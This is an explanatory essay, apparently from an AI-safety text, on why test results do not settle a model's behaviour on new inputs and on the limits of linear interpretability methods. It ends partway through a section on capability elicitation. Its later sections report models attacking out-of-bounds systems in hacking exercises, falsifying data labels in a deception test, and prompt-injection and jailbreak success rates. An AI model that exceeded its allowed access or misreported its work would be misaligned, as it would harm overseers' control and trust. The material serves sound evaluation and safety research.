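# The Limits of Input-Output Evaluation and of Interpretability Based on Linear Representations

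## Tests, inputs and internal activations

Input-output evaluation, also called behavioural testing or black-box testing, judges an AI model only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. It includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. *Evaluation Techniques*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, describes the vast majority of evaluations as behavioural and the internal techniques as still under development.

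Tests cover only some of the inputs a model will receive in use. Interpretability methods usually assume something about how the model stores information, and that assumption may be false. These problems interact because people often turn to interpretability for cases that tests don't cover.

### A network is a function, a test is a sample

A trained neural network is a mathematical function f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. For a network that sorts photographs, X is every image of a certain size and Y is a list of labels. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, X is every text up to some maximum length, and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer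 is complete.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does, and so determines which function the network computes. The parameters normally stay fixed afterwards, but some developers keep updating a model while it is in use. Test results then describe an earlier version of the model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

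Each layer between a model's input and output takes in lists of numbers, transforms them and passes the result on. Input-output evaluation ignores these computations. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model as using only pairs (x, f(x)), with x taken from a finite test set inside X. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible inputs that are just ten tokens long, so a benchmark of a few thousand questions covers a negligible fraction of them.

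An evaluator has to treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly treats evaluation questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" and derives his statistical formulas from that assumption. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST (February 2026), separates the usual score into benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions.

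Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, with one try at each. Its benchmark accuracy, the score on those 200 questions, is 75%. Its generalized accuracy, the score it would get across all questions of the same kind, could plausibly lie anywhere from 69% to 81%, since another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. The distinction can change how models rank. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

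These inferences apply only to questions similar to those tested. The margin of six points on either side of 75% accounts only for random variation in which questions were sampled from one population, so it can't be used to estimate results on questions from a different one.

### Input distributions, support and shift

An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input, according to how often that input turns up in some setting. Training, testing and each way of using the model have their own distributions. A distribution is easier to picture for photographs from a single camera than for language. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) observes that the line between familiar and unfamiliar data is less clear for text than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because there is no natural way to write down the distribution of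 natural language. People usually judge whether a prompt is "out of distribution" rather than calculate it.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If a benchmark contains only English arithmetic problems, a French poem lies outside its support. For a continuous quantity, every exact value has probability zero, so the support is the range in which values can fall. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on functions generated from random numbers between −1 and 1, then tested it on functions generated from other ranges. Numbers between 0 and 1 stay within the original support, though they leave out its negative half. About half of the numbers between 0 and 2 fall outside it, as do almost all of those between 1 and 2.

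Each of those changes is a distribution shift: a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and the inputs it later meets. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes the condition as p_train ≠ p_test and divides it by what changes:

- In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes and the right answer to each input stays the same. A medical model moves to a new hospital with different scanners.
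- In label shift the frequency of the answers changes. Flu season arrives and more of the patients have flu, but a patient with flu looks the same as before.
- In concept shift the right answer itself changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion and then became slang for something good.

A model with fixed parameters gives the same output to an input before and after concept shift, but that output becomes wrong. Covariate shift is the kind of shift that matters for predicting what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

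Foundation models are large models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. People disagree about how often real inputs to these models fall outside the training support. *Contextures* (2025) argues that the training set is so large that test inputs missing from it are very unlikely, so one need only study the case where the test support is a subset of the training support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues instead that a language model in use encounters new laws, prompt styles, tools and users, and that broad training sharpens the question without removing it.

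The *Contextures* argument may be reasonable for the training data, but it helps much less with tests, whose support is far narrower. Safety tests are restricted further because, as *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* notes, evidence gathered before release has to come from inputs that people can safely try, while deployment will bring dangerous ones.

### One sentence inside a language model

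A language model first splits text into tokens. The sentence "She borrowed money from the bank on Monday." becomes nine tokens if the full stop counts as one. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. In a standard transformer, as Barez and colleagues describe it, each layer makes two additions. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second block, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position separately.

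An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model computes one such list per token at each layer, so a model with 32 layers produces 288 of them for "She borrowed money from the bank on Monday.", if each of the eight words and the period is one token. At the token "bank", attention can bring in information from "borrowed" and "money". In "She fished from the bank on Monday." it can bring in information from "fished" instead, and the activation at "bank" will differ.

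The list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension for each entry. In an invented example with only three dimensions, the activation at "bank" is (2, 1, 3) in the borrowing sentence and (−1, 0.5, 3) in the fishing sentence.

A direction is an arrow of length one in this space, for instance (0.6, 0.8, 0). We measure how far an activation extends along it by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The borrowing sentence gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the fishing sentence gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. If activations for financial banks generally scored high and those for river banks low, the direction would be a candidate for how the model represents the difference.

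A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, two give a plane, and more give subspaces of higher dimension. A property with several values, such as the day of the week, may need more than one direction.

Researchers look for directions because individual neurons, the single entries in the list, are often hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to the word "blue", which is easy to interpret, but explain that a neuron commonly responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection.

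A feature is a property of the input that a model may represent internally, such as that a bank mentioned in the text is a financial institution, or that the day is Monday. Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the internal structure itself. They require that the structure's activity predict the presence of the concept and that the structure have a causal effect on behaviour that involves the concept. The first, looser definition leaves open whether any tidy structure exists.

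A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values that researchers train to predict a feature. A speaker in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* gives the simple example of using a probe to tell from a model's internal representations which language a text is in. An accurate prediction shows that the activations contain this information, but *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that probes can reveal features that a model does not use for its task.

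To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers can perform an intervention: they deliberately change the activation, or some other internal part, during a run, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the outputs. For example, they could copy the activation at "bank" from the fishing sentence into the borrowing sentence, at the same layer, and have the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions reeds and mud instead of overdrafts, the later layers depend on information in that activation. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, since the later layers may have got the financial meaning from "borrowed" and "money".

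A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the toy example, adding three times the direction above to the fishing activation gives (0.8, 2.9, 3). This raises its score on the financial measure from −0.2 to 2.8, so the later layers would receive an activation closer to the lender meaning than to the riverside one.

### The two claims

The first claim is that a model's behaviour on one input distribution does not by itself determine its behaviour on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* states it for a training distribution P and a deployment distribution Q: perfect behaviour on the support of P need not constrain behaviour on the support of Q. Write R_P(f) for the model's average error on inputs from P, and R_Q(f) for its average error on inputs from Q. Then

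R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

The algebra is trivial, but it shows what a bigger test can and can't fix. Drawing more questions from P makes the estimate of the first term more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the bracket.

The words "by itself" mean that the step from P to Q needs a further premise, for example about which solutions training tends to find. Without one, several different solutions may fit the same data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. The claim does not imply that models fail whenever the inputs change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that language models have some resilience to mild shifts, but that their performance drops abruptly under severe ones.

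The second claim is that most methods for reading a model's internals assume that the model stores concepts as directions or flat subspaces in activation space. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, which comes in stronger and weaker versions. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. On this view, the activation at "bank" would be a weighted sum of a financial-institution vector, a noun vector, and vectors for whatever else the model keeps track of at that point.

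Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions) all rely on the linear representation hypothesis by design. *Perturbation* (2026) reports that more elaborate causal methods, which search for a subspace that plays a proposed role in the model's computation, often rely on it too. Although most methods do, there are exceptions, such as those that use a language model to put an activation into words.

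The claims are connected because researchers commonly propose examining a model's internals to overcome the limits of testing. Barez and colleagues list providing guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs as one of the jobs for which internal analysis is most needed. In its *Interpretability* agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to use access to internal mechanisms to detect hidden properties such as deception, though it warns that current techniques may not work on future models. The LessWrong post *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* describes the hardest version of the task, in which an investigator must distinguish between two models that behave identically on every input anyone can think to try, when one does so only because it is waiting for an opportunity to do harm.

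The same post gives a more ordinary example of this dependence. A developer trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, but all the X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others from hospital B, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart. Testing on more X-rays with the same split would not expose the problem, and collecting better ones might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

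The developer could instead examine the classifier's internal activations for information about which hospital an X-ray came from. A linear probe has a good chance of finding this information if the network stores it along a direction, and removing that direction can show whether the diagnosis depends on it. But the probe may miss information stored in another form, in which case a classifier that relies on the hospital would pass the inspection. The developer also has to fit the probe on a particular set of X-rays, so, as with input-output testing, the results may not hold for scans from a new machine.

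## Why good results on one set of inputs do not settle behaviour on another

A classifier that had learned to recognise pneumonia would score no better than the one that had learned to tell the hospitals apart if both were tested on X-rays with the same split between hospitals. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that two neural networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing can't give enough assurance of safety for general-purpose AI systems in wide use.

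### The argument by premises

The argument has four steps:

1. A test shows a model's outputs on the inputs in the test. If those inputs are a random sample from some distribution, the test also gives an estimate of the model's average error on that distribution.
2. Many different functions have about the same low error on that distribution.
3. Some of these functions give different outputs on inputs that are rare or absent there.
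4. Test results alone therefore don't show which of these functions the model computes, or what it will do on the rare and absent inputs.

Mathematically, good results on a test do not settle how a model behaves on other inputs, because changing its output on one untested input gives a different function with the same score. Training might never produce that function, so the argument matters in practice only if ordinary training produces models that score alike but differ on inputs people care about. Experiments have to show whether it does.

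Two models can agree on one distribution of inputs without agreeing on every possible input. Suppose one program multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in a table that stops at 999 × 999, and another does long multiplication. They agree on all numbers up to 999, but only the second program can answer 1,000 × 3, because the table has no entry for it. If the programs could only receive numbers below 1,000, they would agree on every possible input, and the difference in mechanism would never show in their behaviour.

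Two models that behave differently must differ in their computation, but models can also compute differently and still give the same output on every input. For someone who cares only about a model's behaviour, its mechanism matters only where it affects outputs on inputs the model might receive. Further training is an exception, because it changes the parameters and can make two models with identical outputs behave differently. Testing cannot establish that two language models agree on every input, because there are far too many inputs to test.

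### What a clean test record rules out

Even when the inputs don't change, a perfect test record leaves room for failures. Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees none. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the tests can't rule out 3,000 failures, though the real number could well be zero. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

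The 0.03% bound assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 100 prompts and makes 100 light rewordings of each, the rewordings of one prompt may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%.

The calculation also assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If they don't, the developer needs a second calculation.

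### Rare in testing, common in use

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use. Let L(x) be the model's error on x, say 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The average error in use is the sum of Q(x)L(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

R_Q(f) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] · P(x)L(x) ≤ max [Q(x)/P(x)] · R_P(f).

In words, the error in use is at most the error in testing times the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any input.

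For example, a model might fail on every prompt in Welsh and on no others. If Welsh makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts, the test error is 0.001%. If a Welsh council then adopts the model and 1 in 100 of its prompts are in Welsh, the error in use is 1%. The error has grown by a factor of 1,000, which is the ratio of the two shares and the most the bound allows.

A sample of 10,000 test prompts would contain no Welsh about 90% of the time. The developer would then see no failures, calculate a failure rate of at most 0.03%, and expect no more than 3,000 failures in 10 million uses, but the council and its residents would see 100,000. A developer who knew that some inputs might be up to 1,000 times more common in use than in testing could only have promised a failure rate below 30%, which is too weak to be much use.

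If the test could not have included Welsh, P(x) is zero for Welsh inputs, so the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true for any cue that occurs only in real use, which matters because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

Developers rarely know the ratio. They can estimate it for a category they have thought of, such as a language, but not for prompts in general. The formula is mostly useful for showing how a negligible error can become a serious one without any change in the model.

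### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that ordinary training can produce models that score alike on one set of inputs but behave differently on another. They fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times, each time training it further on the same narrower task. Every run used the same data and the same initial BERT. The runs differed only in the starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

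The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On new examples from MNLI, the dataset the training examples came from, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. These results gave no reason to prefer one copy over another.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is full of sentences on which crude shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on swaps like this, and from 5% to 55% across all the examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would have scored 50%.

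The copies performed reasonably consistently on five of HANS's six main categories. Even among the word-overlap examples, all 100 made the same mistake on passives, scoring 4% or less when they had to recognise that "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers. The best copies hadn't mastered English grammar either, since 66% is only modestly better than guessing.

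Some variation between runs comes from which questions the test happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this chance variation from real differences, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a different task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of error between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points across the whole distribution. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation was real. Chance may well explain some of the 1.2-point spread on MNLI, but it can't plausibly explain a spread from 0% to 66%.

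The copies also appear to have differed internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some of the 100 models as relying on syntax and others as treating a sentence almost like an unordered bag of words. According to the same paper, Juneja and colleagues had found that these groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. The loss landscape is the error that training tries to reduce, measured at every possible setting of the parameters. Separate basins suggest that the groups are distinct solutions with worse models between them.

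### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalised the problem beyond BERT in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on new data from the training distribution. Testing on held-out data, which is set aside from the same source as the training data, confirms that the developer has one of these near-optimal models. It supports a claim about average performance on future data from that source, but it can't show which of the models the developer has.

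D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. They illustrate the familiar kind with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, which could draw on information missing from the photograph, so a model had to use them to get the best possible score on the training distribution. Every well-trained model would therefore share this defect. In underspecification, a model without the defect could score just as well, but the procedure does not ensure that the developer gets one.

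An epidemic model with two parameters illustrates the problem: β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not the individual values of β and D.

A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and another with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the standard formula for an epidemic's peak gives 30% of the population infected at the same time for the first disease and about 4.5% for the second. In their own simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found parameter pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

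The same paper repeats the exercise with neural networks, using many training runs that differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices such as starting values and data order:

- Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test gave little indication of its score on the pixelated one.
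- Ten copies of a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for four familiar types of camera and clearly different ones for the new type.
- One hundred versions of BERT, from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 at judging whether sentences have similar meanings. The correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

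These results aren't equally strong. The new camera supplied only 287 images, and ten models is a small group. The spread among image classifiers also depended heavily on how the images were damaged, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points on brightened images. But the same pattern appears in several fields, and retraining with a few new seeds is a conservative test for it, since it reaches only some of the near-optimal models that training could produce.

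### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Comparing seeds reveals an ambiguity only if the seeds resolve it differently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that consistently resolved an ambiguity in the same wrong way. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. One of the environments was CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

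The agent still avoided obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had led to the same reward, so no one could tell from the training results which goal the agent had learned.

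The behaviour was consistent across random seeds. Such agreement is evidence that training strongly favours a solution, but that solution may not be the one the developer wanted. A developer who trained several agents and saw them all behave the same way when the coins were moved might therefore have been wrongly reassured.

In one maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking the colour and seeking the shape, so this counts as a failure only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

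Observing an agent on new inputs doesn't fully identify its goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be aiming to move right or to reach the tall wall there. Their additional experiments favoured moving right. Each new test can rule out some explanations, but only ones that someone has thought of.

More varied training can help. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it. That small change addressed a known ambiguity, but sometimes more variety is needed. In another maze, the researchers placed the reward at random within a region in one corner, and agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

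*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. Standard methods maximise average reward over the training environments, so an agent can come close to the best average while failing in rare environments, which contribute little to it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward and impossible when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard one, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. The approach also accounts only for environments that the designers have made available.

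### Language models from different seeds

Repeating such experiments on large language models is expensive because each copy needs its own pretraining, the long initial phase of training on a huge body of text. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed between language models trained with different seeds but otherwise identical. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster.

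This is some reason to expect less variation between seeds as models grow, at least on ordinary text. But the agreement was uneven. Models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones, and on function words such as "the" than on content words, so the seed mattered more where there were fewer training examples.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) comes closer to the BERT experiment. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only under code names, so a model had to infer their arrangement from these statements. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were all within 5% of one another.

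Each model then learned a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model solved 89% of new problems of this kind. On problems that mixed cities from the two groups, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%.

Pretraining loss predicted these scores poorly. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30% on the mixed problems, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. A developer who kept only the model with the lowest loss would probably have missed all 15.

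Yang and Park also tested whether the cause lay inside the models. They took a model that did well on the mixed problems and trained weak models to imitate its outputs on pretraining text. The weak models' top predictions then matched that model's slightly more often, up from 81% to about 84%, but after fine-tuning they still scored only 7% on the mixed problems. Copying outputs on ordinary text had not given them what they lacked. When they were instead trained to match the better model's activations at the fifth layer, and this training continued during fine-tuning, their scores rose to 27% and 28%.

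Transferring activations also worked in two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models pretrained with several different random seeds. In the smaller model, which has 160 million parameters, it raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step problems from 25.6% to 40.3%. But most of the evidence comes from artificial data about cities, and both Pythia models are much smaller than commercial ones. The experiments also examine how models behave after further training, so they are most relevant to developers who test a model and then fine-tune it.

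### Which solution training finds

If several solutions fit the data, it would help to know which one to expect. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it uses simpler features. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to make the idea of simplicity more exact. This is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of neural networks and similar systems, which he has developed over more than two decades.

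Most results in the theory are about Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters rather than settling on one. After seeing n training examples, it raises the probability of the settings that fit them well. The updated probabilities are called the posterior, and the posterior probability of a solution is the total for all the settings in a small region around it.

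For a solution w and a large number of examples n, this probability depends mainly on the sum

n · ℓ(w) + λ(w) · ln n,

and the smaller the sum, the higher the probability. Here ℓ(w) is the average loss per training example. λ(w) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that works roughly like a count of the parameters the solution effectively uses. A solution has a low coefficient if one can vary the parameters around it in many ways without much increase in loss. On a picture of the loss landscape it sits in a broad basin, and a complex solution sits in a narrow one.

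Now compare a simple solution s with a complex and more accurate solution c. The log-odds, which are positive when s is more probable and negative when c is, come to about

[λ(c) − λ(s)] · ln n − [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)] · n.

The first term is the advantage of being simple, and the second is the penalty for being less accurate. Both grow with the number of examples, n, but ln n grows far more slowly than n, so the penalty eventually outweighs the advantage.

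How long this takes depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose the complexity gap is 50 and the loss gap is 0.01, which means that the simple solution gives the right answers about 1% less probability on average:

| Training examples (n) | Advantage of simplicity (50 × ln n) | Penalty for inaccuracy (0.01 × n) | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 10 | +335 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 100 | +361 |
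| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,000 | −424 |

The simple solution remains more probable as long as n/ln n is below 50/0.01 = 5,000, which holds up to about 54,500 examples. The switch is abrupt. A Bayesian learner would be practically certain of the simple solution at 10,000 examples and of the complex one at 100,000.

If the two solutions fit the training distribution equally well, neither is penalised for inaccuracy, and the simple one has an advantage that grows with n. In this underspecified case, more data of the same kind only makes things worse for a developer who wanted the complex solution. If the complex solution is slightly more accurate, enough data will favour it, but a developer who stops too early still gets the simple one. Training can therefore fail to produce the intended solution even when that solution fits the training distribution best.

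Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They imagine training data that express a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and which fully aligned behaviour fits better than any other behaviour does. Following the whole constitution and every specification may require handling many exceptions and edge cases accurately. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler, and training might arrive at that heuristic and stay there.

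Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that researchers need a science of how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Most alignment techniques, including fine-tuning on curated examples and training on human preferences, change the training data. Since researchers don't understand these links well, they argue, there is no sound basis for confidence that the techniques will work on advanced systems.

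The experiments with BERT, image classifiers and game-playing agents support the claim that good test results on one set of inputs do not settle behaviour on another. Applying this argument to alignment is more speculative. Nobody has measured the complexity gap or the loss gap between an aligned language model and a misaligned one, so we can't yet use the theory to predict whether training would need 50,000 examples to get past a dangerous shortcut or more than any developer has. Even if tests on one distribution are not enough, we would need a further argument to show that a mathematical science of structure is required, since some people expect broader empirical testing to be enough.

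### Does ordinary training follow the Bayesian pattern?

Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Gradient descent starts from a random setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. It follows a single path and can get stuck. The formula above describes the posterior, and nobody has proved that gradient descent ends up where the posterior probability is highest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions gradient descent favours change with more training steps in much the same way as those a Bayesian learner favours change with more examples.

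Their main evidence comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which uses a task whose competing solutions can be written down in advance. Each input is a series of 16 noisy examples of a linear relationship between eight numbers and a result. The transformer has to predict each result from the examples before it. In training, the examples are drawn from a fixed set of M relationships.

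A model can solve this by memorising the collection and working out which of the M relationships best explain the examples so far. It can also use ridge regression, a statistical method that estimates the relationship from the examples alone and works just as well on relationships outside the collection. Memorising gives a lower loss than ridge regression on the training distribution but a higher loss on new relationships. As M grows, memorising becomes more complex and its accuracy advantage shrinks.

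The theory therefore predicts different paths for different values of M, and Carroll and colleagues found them. When M was very small, the transformers went straight to memorising. When M was between 16 and 128, they first moved towards ridge regression and then switched to memorising, so their error on new relationships fell and later rose. When M was 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the trained models' local learning coefficients. The coefficient for memorising increased with M and overtook the one for ridge regression around the values of M where the detour towards ridge regression first appeared, as the theory predicts.

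In these experiments, the simpler solution was the one that worked on new inputs. This doesn't contradict Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, since the formula favours simple solutions, whether good or bad. But it means that a preference for simplicity is not in itself a reason to expect misaligned behaviour. In the middle range of M, longer training made the models worse on new relationships, even though it brought them closer to the best solution for the training distribution.

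The match with Bayesian theory is also incomplete. The theory implies that transformers should always switch from ridge regression to memorising eventually, because memorising is at least slightly more accurate for any finite collection. But this never happened in the experiments with larger collections. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have been too small, that the training may have been too short, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here, but they leave the question open. They also knew both solutions from the start, whereas anyone forecasting a language model's behaviour this way would first have to identify the candidate solutions.

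## How far behavioural testing can be extended

A developer who can't list the candidate solutions can still test a model on more inputs and choose those inputs better. Some methods for doing this have a good record, but each method relies on an assumption about the inputs or the model that its own results can't confirm.

### What a success and a failure prove

When a model fails a test problem, it may only have needed a clearer prompt, another tool or a few more attempts, so the failure doesn't prove that it lacks the capability. A success does prove the capability, but only if the problem is new to the model, since a model that had memorised the answers would also pass.

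Evaluators distinguish capabilities, which are what a model can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. For a dangerous capability, they want to know the best result that anyone could get from the model, so the test can legitimately include unnatural prompts and expert help. A propensity is how often the model does something, which depends on the situations it meets. One harmful act in a test proves that the model will sometimes act that way in similar situations, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in use. Even a thousand harmless acts don't prove that the model will never act harmfully.

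OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, describes a test in which Astra worked on extremely hard hacking exercises while a forbidden shortcut was available on a neighbouring system. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test involved only two planted services.

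The same document reports different simulated hacking exercises that AISI ran on Astra. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its apparent tendency to go out of bounds was therefore 0%, 0.4% or 12%, depending on the situation.

Rare behaviour also takes many runs to detect. In a simulated research task designed by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels.

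### Harder and more varied inputs

The simplest way to extend behavioural testing is to test more inputs, including prompts that people or other models write to cause failures. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks that use text from an outside source to try to redirect the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% on Astra and 27.0% on Sol.

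That is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better than Sol does. To conclude that it resists attacks in general, a developer has to assume that future attackers will resemble the ones in the test. OpenAI partly checks this assumption with its fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of those prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of training, so the check covers only one new attacker.

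Prompts chosen for their difficulty can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI notes this about its own benchmarks, which consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with automated searches for bad behaviour, which can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input.

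### Fine-tuning to bring out capabilities

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer needs an upper bound on what the model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how the developer can get one by replacing the people or the model that might cause harm with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

For human misuse, this mostly means comparing skill and labour. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. If the contractors fail, the terrorists probably would too. But the team can't represent everyone who might work on a model once it can be downloaded. Its result also goes out of date as methods improve, though a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the test.

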